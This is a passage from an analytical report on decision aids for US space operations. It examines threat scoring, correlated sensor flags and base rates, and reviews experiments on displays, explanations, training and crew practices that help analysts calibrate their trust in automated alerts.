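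The rule also causes omissions. A satellite that jammed another from far away would have a low proximity score, so the data would record no jamming. Both satellites in the example belonged to China, so the approach was presumably an inspection or an exercise, but the aid would still give it the top score.

This calculation is a small part of what Brown and colleagues want to build. Space Command keeps a list of the assets it most needs to protect. Once a year, experts from several agencies meet to score, from 1 to 5, each asset's importance, the threats to it and its weak points. The commander can then adjust the result. A decision aid would automate much of this process. An analyst might mistake the aid's output for a fresh measurement, when it rests partly on expert opinions that could be eleven months old.

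The aid would link these scores in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory have proposed a chain that runs from the actor to the threat, the weak point, the asset, and the mission that would be harmed.

Such a network needs a table of probabilities for every combination of causes. An event with ten possible causes, each present or absent, needs 2¹⁰ or 1,024 rows. The laboratory plans to avoid this with "noisy-Boolean" formulas. In a common one, the noisy-OR, each cause has a single probability p of producing the event by itself:

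P(event) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

The formula then needs ten numbers instead of 1,024 rows, but it assumes that the causes act independently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a close approach alone has a 50% chance of ending a satellite's mission, and so does jamming alone. The formula gives 75% for both together. If the jamming entry only repeats the fact that the satellites are close, the right answer is still 50%.

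### What a ranking or a single number hides

Once every event has a score, software can sort the events, and people will start with the highest-scored ones. Brown and colleagues open with a case in which people did the sorting. In January 2023, a Chinese surveillance balloon entered US airspace. The government had already reported that it was coming, but analysts had not rated the threat highly enough to flag the report as urgent.

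Ranking software can lead analysts to make omission errors every day. If a platform lists 300 events and an analyst has time to open only the first 30, she will never look at a hostile event ranked 31st, even though an engineer testing the detector would count it as a hit.

Ignoring the ranking would usually be worse. An analyst who opened 30 of the 300 events at random would have only a 10% chance of finding the hostile one, so even a mediocre ranking should help her. She still needs to remember that an event may rank low because the software had little data on it.

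A single number also can't show how good the data behind it are. Suppose one satellite is well tracked at a moderate distance and gets a proximity score of 3. Another is tracked so poorly that it is equally likely to be very close (a score of 5) or far away (a score of 1). If the software reports the average, the second satellite also gets a 3, even though it needs another observation at once and the first needs only to be watched.

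A confidence figure helps only if the analyst knows what it refers to. The Space Review's *Space sensemaking and space domain understanding*, an article promoting the telescope company ExoAnalytic, claims 99% confidence for each of four automated steps between a telescope image and a detected maneuver. Multiplying the four figures gives 96% for the whole process. If confidence in each step were 90%, the result would be 65.6%.

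The multiplication is correct if errors at different steps are unrelated. Otherwise, the chance that all four steps are right could be from 96% to 99% in the first case and from 60% to 90% in the second. The article uses the comparison to argue for better data, and the comparison does show how fast small errors build up.

As in the base-rate example, the chance that a particular maneuver flag is right also depends on how common real maneuvers are, and it can be far below 96%. If 1 in 100 updates involved a real maneuver, and the software detected 96% of these and wrongly flagged 4% of the others, only about one flag in five would be correct.

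### Lost source labels and false agreement

When software merges several reports into one event, it may drop the names of the sensors that produced them, sometimes for a good reason such as secrecy. Barbara Golf, an adviser at Space Systems Command, told the 2025 AMOS Conference, a yearly meeting on space tracking, about "event ledgers" that let machines share data across classification levels. A user with a lower clearance might receive an event from such a ledger without learning which secret sensor detected it. The user then couldn't tell whether the event confirmed an earlier report or repeated it.

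The difference can be very large. In the earlier peacetime example, one event in 10,000 was hostile, and a flag raised the odds to 1 to 101, or about 1%. The effect of a second flag depends on how often it would appear in hostile and harmless cases that the first tool had already flagged:

odds after both flags = odds after the first × P(second flag | hostile, first flag) ÷ P(second flag | harmless, first flag)

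If the second tool is independent and equally accurate, the fraction is 99% ÷ 1%, or 99. The odds become 99 to 101, a probability of about 50%. If the second tool uses the same data in the same way, it always repeats the first one's answer. The fraction is then 100% ÷ 100%, or 1, and the probability stays at about 1%.

Real tools may share some data but not all. As a simple model, suppose that the second tool copies the first tool's answer in some share of cases and judges independently in the rest:

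| Share of cases in which the second tool copies the first | Probability that the event is hostile after two flags |
|---|---|
| 0% | about 50% |
| 1% | about 33% |
| 10% | about 8% |
| 50% | about 2% |
| 100% | about 1% |

If the second tool copies the first in just 10% of cases, its flag loses most of its value, because independent false alarms seldom coincide. A fully independent tool would wrongly confirm 1% of the first tool's false alarms, while one that copies 10% of the time would confirm about 11%.

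An officer who treats these two tools as independent will think the chance of hostility is about 50% when it is really 8%. The gap is wider with three flags, where the probability would be 99% if the tools were independent and 1% if they were copies. The officer may then make a commission error even though she weighted each flag correctly on its own. Someone who interviewed her afterwards could easily blame automation bias when the real fault was missing information about sources.

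The opposite mistake is just as possible. An officer who knows that her platform often repeats flags may assume that any second flag is a copy of the first. If the second flag came from an independent source, she will leave her estimate at 1% when it should be 50%, and may dismiss a real attack.

Warnings based on different sensors aren't necessarily independent. If a radar and a telescope both detect a harmless burn toward another satellite, tools using their data may both flag it as hostile for the same mistaken reason. Judging whether the burn is hostile requires evidence beyond detecting the burn itself.

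Measured interference would be one example, and some of it is available. Golf said that commercial communications satellites sit at roughly every degree around the geostationary belt and could detect jammers. Lt. Gen. Dennis Bythewood, who commands US Space Forces–Space, said that companies already report jamming they experience to his command, according to DVIDS (2026), a military news service. Such reports could replace the assumed jamming variable in Brown and colleagues' aid.

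The companies' reports would need to be used with care, because Bythewood's command also sends the companies threat information. An operator who has heard about a suspected jammer may blame it for an ordinary equipment fault, and her report will then seem to confirm the original suspicion. Analysts could create a similar loop if their knowledge is built into the decision aid, as Brown and colleagues recommend. An analyst may then find her opinion supported by a score that is partly based on it.

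A well-designed platform can avoid much of this double counting. The builders of a Bayesian network can connect two flags to the single radar track that produced them, so that the second flag adds no weight. People with separate screens would struggle to do that calculation in their heads, and may not know that the feeds share a source. Fusion software could therefore be better than people at detecting false agreement, as long as its builders record where each piece of data came from.

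### Claims about faster decisions

The most dramatic claims about speed come from outside space operations. Kahn and colleagues, relying on Manson's reporting, write that US Central Command used Maven extensively in the war against Iran. Maven reportedly got information to senior commanders for a decision in minutes instead of the hours or days it used to take, and helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time.

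These claims cover how quickly information moved and how many attacks followed, but not how many targets were correctly identified or whether commanders spent more or less time on each decision. Commanders might have had more time to think if Maven only shortened the wait for information, but they would have had less if the number of targets grew faster than the staff did.

In an earlier claim, 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps using Maven reportedly matched a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that needed more than 2,000 support staff. Kahn and colleagues also say that Maven cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. The staffing figures differ by the same factor, so the statement about time may be a garbled version of the saving in people. The staffing comparison doesn't measure how many errors either group made.

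Accuracy was a stated goal of at least one Air Force experiment. Smith (2025), in *Air Force Tests Combat Use of Palantir's Maven AI System*, reports that a squadron at Nellis Air Force Base combined Maven with another AI system to look for improvements in the speed, scale and accuracy of targeting. The stated goal shows that the Air Force considered accuracy something it could test, though it is not evidence that accuracy improved.

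Program offices mostly promise speed from space software. Space Systems Command's announcement of the Kronos prototype quotes a colonel who calls "decision dominance" a prerequisite for superiority in space. Brown and colleagues argue that a decision aid could quickly recalculate threats, whereas planning a mission and adjusting a satellite take many days. But they attribute those days to authorization and settling competing priorities as well as to analysis, so faster calculation would shorten only the analysis.

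According to DOT&E's *Space C2*, analysts checked in fiscal year 2024 that ATLAS met the minimum accuracy standards of the older programs. This check can establish that the new software calculates orbits as well as the old, but not that an analyst will notice when one of those orbits is wrong. *Space C2* also reports that four test events that year produced no relevant operational data.

The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, says that measuring usability and users' workload, fatigue and frustration is "more critical than ever" as the military uses more AI. It adds that surveys are often the only way to do this. Surveys suit those four subjects, but they would be weaker evidence of misplaced trust, as Hallmark's trust questionnaires were.

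Measuring the accuracy of decisions requires events with a known answer. Greg Furlich of the University of Colorado Boulder won a prize at the 2025 AMOS Conference for a poster on evaluating a space battle management system by using civilian launches as live exercises. After a civilian launch, the satellite's operator can say where it went. Evaluators could then time each decision and count the wrong ones, with and without the fused display. They could not test judgments about hostile intent this way, because civilian launches involve none.

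### The case for fusion

Without fusion, analysts spend much of their time collecting data. Brown and colleagues describe intelligence analysts logging into several systems and combining the results by hand, which is slow and produces different answers from different analysts. An analyst who needs ten minutes to find the tracking data behind a maneuver flag will be tempted to skip it. In experiments, people checked less when checking took more work.

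Suppose an analyst has 40 flags to examine in an eight-hour shift, which allows 12 minutes for each. If finding the data takes nine minutes, she has three left to study it. A fused platform that cuts the search to two minutes leaves her ten minutes to study the data.

She loses that benefit if her supervisor gives her more flags in response. With 100 flags in the same shift, she would have less than five minutes for each, and after the search she would again have about three minutes to study the data. The squadron could truthfully report that it was processing flags two and a half times as fast. It might catch more threats because it looked at more events, but no flag would be checked more carefully than before.

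Fusion can also reveal a threat that would be invisible in separate feeds. An analyst on one system might see a foreign satellite drift slightly closer to an American one and reasonably ignore it. A communications officer on another system might see brief interference and attribute it to a fault. If each observation is ten times as likely in an attack as in harmless circumstances, and the two are independent, then together they are 100 times as likely in an attack, which could justify an urgent request for more tracking.

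## Tests of displays, training and procedures meant to improve judgment

An analyst with all the right data on one screen can still misread it or stop looking at it. Researchers and military trainers have proposed remedies ranging from showing a confidence level beside each alert to running exercises against simulated enemy satellites, and a few have worked in experiments with simulated spacecraft. But a remedy that stops people from following wrong alerts can also make them ignore right ones, so tests need to measure both errors.

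### How a cure for overtrust can cause undertrust

Suppose a squadron warns its analysts about automation bias and tells them to be more skeptical. Before the warning, one analyst accepts 95% of the software's right recommendations and 60% of its wrong ones. Afterwards she accepts 75% and 30%. These numbers are invented, and the example counts every rejection of a right recommendation as an error. Out of 100 recommendations, her average number of errors depends on how good the software is:

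| Recommendations that are right | Errors before the warning | Errors after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10.5 | 25.5 |
| 60% | 27 | 27 |
| 50% | 32.5 | 27.5 |

With the best software, the warning reduces the number of wrong recommendations she follows from six to three, but it increases the number of correct ones she rejects from 4.5 to 22.5. An experimenter who planted wrong alerts and counted only how many she followed would judge the warning a success, because that count leaves out the correct recommendations she rejected.

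The value of the warning also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If following a wrong recommendation does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the warning is worthwhile unless the software is right more than about 94% of the time.

The warning changes how much evidence the analyst demands, but it doesn't help her tell good recommendations from bad ones. A note that the last radar observation is five days old would help more, because it gives her a reason to doubt that particular alert. Information specific to an alert can make her less likely both to accept bad recommendations and to reject good ones.

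### Confidence levels and graded alerts

The simplest such remedy is to show how sure the software is. Dutta, Josan and colleagues tested this in *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (2026), a randomized experiment in which people diagnosed simulated spacecraft anomalies with an AI agent called Daphne. Each person completed one session in which Daphne gave only a qualitative rating of how likely each diagnosis was, and another in which it gave a numerical likelihood and a detailed justification. Both sessions mixed fairly certain diagnoses with less certain ones.

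When the diagnosis was uncertain, people performed worse, trusted Daphne less and relied less on its advice. This drop in trust is consistent with calibrated trust. The fuller explanations improved performance most in the uncertain cases.

The abstract reports the direction of these effects but no sample size or effect sizes, so the benefit might be large or small. Dutta and colleagues also added the numbers and the justifications together, so either could have produced the improvement. A squadron that put only a percentage beside each alert might not get the same result.

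A display should also show the tracking error and the miss distance next to a collision probability, so that an operator can check for dilution within seconds.

Graded alerts turn confidence into a few levels, such as red and amber. In the earlier peacetime example, software flagged 99 hostile events and 9,999 harmless ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it marks the strongest flags red and the rest amber:

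| Level | Hostile | Harmless | Share that are hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 80 | 320 | 20% |
| Amber | 19 | 9,679 | about 0.2% |

Without spending extra time, an analyst can now give 400 red flags the attention she once had to spread over 10,098 flags. She is also more likely to take a red flag seriously because one in five is real. But she may treat amber flags as harmless. An amber event is still nearly 2,000 times as likely to be hostile as an unflagged one, and if she never opens amber flags, she will miss 19 hostile events that the software detected.

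Graded warnings help only if the grades reflect real differences in the evidence. If a designer colors flags by how important the threatened satellite is, red will show how serious a mistake would be, and an analyst who reads it as the probability of a threat will respond to too many false alarms.

### Explanations

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025) assigned each of 30 people to an AI agent of high, medium or low accuracy. Each person worked both with and without explanations. When they had explanations, people performed better, trusted the agent more, understood the situation better and felt more confident.

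The agent's accuracy affected people's performance, workload and confidence, but had no significant effect on their trust. This suggests that their trust was poorly calibrated, but the experiment had only ten people in each group. With groups that small, an experiment can reliably detect only very large differences between two groups, of about 1.3 standard deviations or more.

*Comparing levels and types of situational awareness* (Daronnat et al., 2022) tested six visual explanations on 180 people in an online task. People performed best with explanations that helped them notice the relevant facts, but explanations that helped them understand what the facts meant produced more trust. The display that users trust most may therefore not be the one that helps them most.

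Daronnat et al. also found that explanations helped more when they described the situation than when they steered people toward a choice. In an orbital warning, a descriptive explanation would be "the satellite has moved 3 kilometers closer since its last pass" rather than "move your satellite." This agrees with the earlier finding that wrong advice does more harm when it recommends an action.

Accurate explanations can also mislead people. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a paper on AI for medical images, found that correct explanations led people to agree with the AI when it was wrong, and that explanations with many errors made people do worse when it was right. A threat display could cause both problems. For example, it might correctly report that a foreign satellite fired its thrusters and came closer, but wrongly conclude that the satellite is hostile. An analyst who checks the two facts and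 finds them true may accept the conclusion because of them.

Explanations may also be least reliable in the cases where analysts need them most. *Evaluating the Reliability of Explainable Machine Learning for Spacecraft Actuator Fault Detection* tested LIME and SHAP, two common methods for estimating which inputs led software to its answer, on simulated faults in thrusters and reaction wheels. Both methods picked out the right inputs when a fault was severe, but did worse when the fault was subtle or the fault detector was poor. If the same is true of maneuver detectors, explanations would be less reliable for doubtful burns than for obvious ones.

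Boyer, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human-Autonomy Teaming Task*, compared several types of explanation in a spaceflight simulator where the situation kept changing. They measured performance, workload, trust, awareness of the situation and which explanation people preferred. Collecting all five measures from the same people is useful because, as with Daronnat et al.'s displays, the explanation that does best on one measure may do worse on another.

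Relatively few experiments involve a task like approving an avoidance maneuver. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, lists six studies (35% of its total) in which people responded to proposals from automation. The tasks included defending a base with unmanned vehicles and keeping aircraft apart.

### Showing people what the software knows

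An alternative is to show people the conditions the software is working in and let them judge for themselves. *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) compared this with giving explanations. The 180 participants, recruited online, played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and decided whether to land a probe along a proposed path. Everyone saw six charts about the path and made a first decision, then received an AI's recommendation and made a final decision.

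One group received no additional information. A second received a one-sentence explanation of the AI's recommendation. A third saw three screens about the probe's position, the weather and the expected entry angle before looking at the path, and a fourth received both the screens and the explanation. The AI was right 60% of the time and failed in particular weather conditions.

People without help made the right final decision about 70% of the time. Each of the other groups was right about 80% of the time, with no significant difference among them. Even the group without help did better than someone who always followed the AI, who would have been right 60% of the time.

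The groups differed more in how the AI influenced them. People who got only the explanation changed their decisions to match the AI slightly more often than people who saw the context. Srivastava and Feigh report that those who saw the context could also tell more accurately when the AI was wrong. This is closer to calibrated trust, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The table lists a p-value below 0.0001 for the differences in influence, but the test statistic beside it corresponds to about 0.02. The data for the unaided and context-only groups also came from earlier experiments, so the results may partly reflect differences between the people who signed up at different times.

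None of the help, including the context screens and explanations, prevented overtrust. When the AI was wrong, people who had help still agreed with it in roughly 40% of cases, though some of them had probably made the same mistake before they saw its recommendation. The help also raised mental demand, with context screens raising it slightly more than explanations.

The context may have worked well because one of the screens showed the weather, which caused the AI's failures. A display for maneuver flags could similarly show the age of the last observation and any recent surge in atmospheric drag, since old observations and drag surges are known causes of false flags. This would be harder for designers of threat scores, who would have to know what makes a judgment of intent fail but rarely learn which judgments failed.

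*Influence of Display Designs on Spaceflight Supervisory Control for Operations and Training* (Buchner, 2025) found that three-dimensional views helped people monitor and supervise spacecraft better than traditional displays did. Virtual reality headsets gave no further benefit for that work, though they showed promise for training. In another experiment, Buchner found that where people looked on the screen helped explain their decisions but could not fully explain their trust.

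### Judging before seeing the score

Once an analyst has seen a high threat score, she may look for reasons to agree with it. If she writes down her own estimate before seeing it, her judgment stays a separate piece of evidence. In the earlier example of two threat detectors, the second flag lost most of its value if it copied the first in a tenth of cases. If the score sways an analyst that often, her agreement adds no more evidence than that second flag.

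*To trust or to think* (2021), cited in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), concludes that "cognitive forcing functions" can reduce overreliance on AI. These are steps that make people think before they accept an answer, such as making their own decision before seeing the AI's advice. The experiments on Mars landings and on West Point cadets can't show how much deciding first helps, because all the participants did it. Some people in both experiments still accepted wrong advice.

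Srivastava and Feigh did vary a related step, by making half of their participants mark each of the six charts as good, bad or uncertain before deciding. Their table lists a significant effect of this marking on accuracy (p = 0.014). In the text, however, they write that only the context and explanations had a significant effect, and they don't say whether marking raised or lowered accuracy. Marking also accounted for most of the extra time participants took.

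Writing a single number takes seconds, so delay is a smaller risk than algorithm aversion. An analyst who has committed herself to an estimate may defend it against better advice. A squadron could reduce that risk by treating the first estimate as a draft she can revise. It could also keep the drafts and compare them with the software's record on maneuver flags to see whether its analysts should defer to the software more or less.

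### Accountability for accuracy

People may check more carefully if they expect to explain their decisions. In Skitka's simulator, students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both omission and commission. That fits the idea, but careless students may simply have been more willing to agree.

Which mistakes people have to answer for also affects how they respond to warnings. The earlier rule, which weighs the harm of each mistake, can justify responding to a 1% chance of hostility when a missed attack would be far worse than a needless response. But if an officer's superiors punish both mistakes equally, her personal threshold is 50%, and she has a reason to dismiss a warning that is 40% likely to be real. If they punish only missed attacks, she has a reason to respond to every warning.

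A squadron can avoid rewarding general suspicion or general trust by scoring analysts' probability estimates instead of outcomes. One method squares the difference between the estimate and what happened, counted as 1 for a real event and 0 for a false one. The lowest average is best. If 10% of an analyst's maneuver flags turn out to be real, estimating 10% for each gives an average score of 0.09, compared with 0.10 for always estimating 0% and 0.25 for always estimating 50%. The analyst's best strategy is therefore to report the probability she believes.

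This method takes little of an analyst's time, but someone has to find out which flags were right. It works for maneuvers that an owner will confirm, but not for hostile intent. Harsh penalties could also leave it without the records it needs. Stilwell and colleagues argue that people report errors only where the culture does not punish them for making or reporting mistakes.

### Practice with failures and simulated adversaries

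People may learn more from seeing automation fail than from being told that it can. In Manzey's second experiment, seeing an early wrong diagnosis cut the share of students who followed a later wrong diagnosis from 20% to 5%, without measurably slowing them down. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in 20.

Operators may need a lesson from training years later. Goldberg and Waltz, in *Bridging the Gap*, review research which found that people lose emergency skills much faster than routine ones. They recommend regular refreshers, which can use cheap simulators. Training can also become outdated when software keeps learning. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) warns that people will struggle to keep an accurate picture of a system whose abilities change, and that they may have little time for training. An analyst who practiced on last year's version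 of a maneuver detector may be looking for errors that the current version no longer makes.

Practice can also distort expectations. People notice rare signals better when they expect them, and Goldberg and Waltz suggest inserting simulated events to maintain that expectation. But if half of the events in an exercise are hostile, a flag from the software in the peacetime example is right 99% of the time, compared with 1% on an ordinary night. A trainee who learned in the exercise to act on every flag would then make a commission error on almost every flag that night. Instructors could tell trainees how common attacks are in each exercise, and run some long, dull exercises with no hostile events.

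The same concern applies to the simulated adversaries the Space Force is buying. *Slingshot to embed AI agent in US Space Force space warfare training* (Oxford, 2026) reports that Slingshot Aerospace won a $27 million contract to build its TALOS software into the service's training over 18 months. TALOS learns from recorded spacecraft behavior and imitates it, so trainees face an opponent that adapts to them instead of following a script. The Space Force's training command has already tried it in exercises.

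Oxford describes those trials as a test of whether TALOS was a realistic, unpredictable opponent, and gives no figures on whether trainees judged threats better afterwards. Such software could provide a good test of trainees' judgment, because the people running the exercise know which satellite is hostile. They could make TALOS behave harmlessly in most sessions, plant a few wrong threat scores, and count the wrong scores that trainees followed and the correct ones they dismissed.

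Trainees can learn only so much about intent, even from a realistic simulated opponent. Software that copies recorded behavior can learn how satellites approach and inspect each other, but it has few real attacks to copy. Its hostile satellites will partly reflect what its designers think an attack looks like, and trainees may learn to recognize those assumptions.

### Crew training and fatigue rules

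Members of a watch crew can share a mistake that none of them would defend if asked. Airlines began to train crews against this after a series of accidents in the 1970s, including the collision of two Boeing 747s at Tenerife in 1977. This training, called crew resource management, teaches junior members to speak up and senior members to listen. Crews practice saying aloud what could go wrong and checking that everyone has the same understanding.

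Goldberg and Waltz want to bring this training to satellite operators and surveillance analysts, who have no standard course in it. Their proposed course would have separate parts for people who control satellites and people who track objects. NASA's conjunction analysts have occasionally received similar training. Military crews may need the training more than most, because strict ranks discourage juniors from challenging a senior officer.

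Goldberg and Waltz propose research with operators before anyone designs the training course, and their evidence so far comes from other fields and past disasters. They describe a tired senior operator who misjudges a late conjunction alert until a junior colleague checks the path and corrects him, but they don't say where or when this happened. They blame the 2009 collision between Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251 on poor predictions as well as poor communication. A better-trained crew would have helped with the predictions only if someone had asked how accurate they were.

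In Skitka's study, pairs of students who shared a screen caught no more errors than students working alone. The pairs had no crew training, but assertiveness doesn't help a junior analyst who has seen nothing to object to. This suggests that crew training must teach people to find errors as well as speak up about them. A crew could give one member the raw tracking data and ask them to look for reasons the alert might be wrong. This takes one person's time for every alert it covers, so a busy crew would have to save it for serious ones. The reviewer should also challenge decisions to dismiss alerts, or the crew will only learn to doubt the software.

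*From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of research on people working with AI, describes studies of space-mission teams whose members worked in different places. The resilient teams recovered faster from disruptions and had better calibrated trust. This fits the case for crew training, although good teams may recover quickly and have well-calibrated trust for reasons other than training.

Stilwell and colleagues would also borrow aviation's fatigue rules. Aviation long treated fatigue as a personal weakness before it came to treat it as a risk the organization must manage. A squadron that did the same would plan around the dips in alertness in the early morning and afternoon. Stilwell and colleagues warn that general rules about work schedules are often followed only as a formality, and suggest that space operators copy air traffic control, where the workload also rises and falls.

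They support this with research on controllers and other shift workers, but report no trial of whether the rules make space operators judge alerts better. The rules still have an advantage over a lecture on automation bias, because tiredness slows people and makes their attention lapse, so a rested analyst should be better at spotting both false and real alerts. The main cost is staffing, which a small satellite company with one engineer on call may not be able to afford.

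### Decisions that take minutes and decisions that take hours

When a foreign satellite is already within jamming range, the crew has no time for a remedy that starts after the alert and must rely on preparation, such as alert levels with a known meaning, practice with failures and enough sleep. The display can show the age of the data and the main reason for the alert, but not a page of justification. Srivastava and Feigh's participants had no time limit, so their results don't show that people could absorb three screens of context in a hurry.

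An analyst can still write down an estimate in that time, as long as the display hides only the score. Hiding the alert too would waste some of her few minutes. The crew should also agree in advance what to do if it can't resolve a doubt. A reversible first step, such as preparing a maneuver without carrying it out, would protect against a real attack and do little harm if the warning is false.

Analysts who have hours or days can study an alert's context, ask a colleague to argue against it, call the other satellite's owner and wait for data from an independent sensor. These slower remedies suit most conjunction alerts and many maneuver flags. They also suit threat scores for a satellite that is still far away, though more time may reveal only where it is going.

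Each extra check uses some of the time left to act, so the team needs a deadline for finishing its checks. If a close approach is 60 hours away and the team needs 12 hours to plan and carry out a maneuver, it has 48 hours to investigate. An operator who requests another radar pass after that is in effect deciding not to maneuver, because too little time remains.
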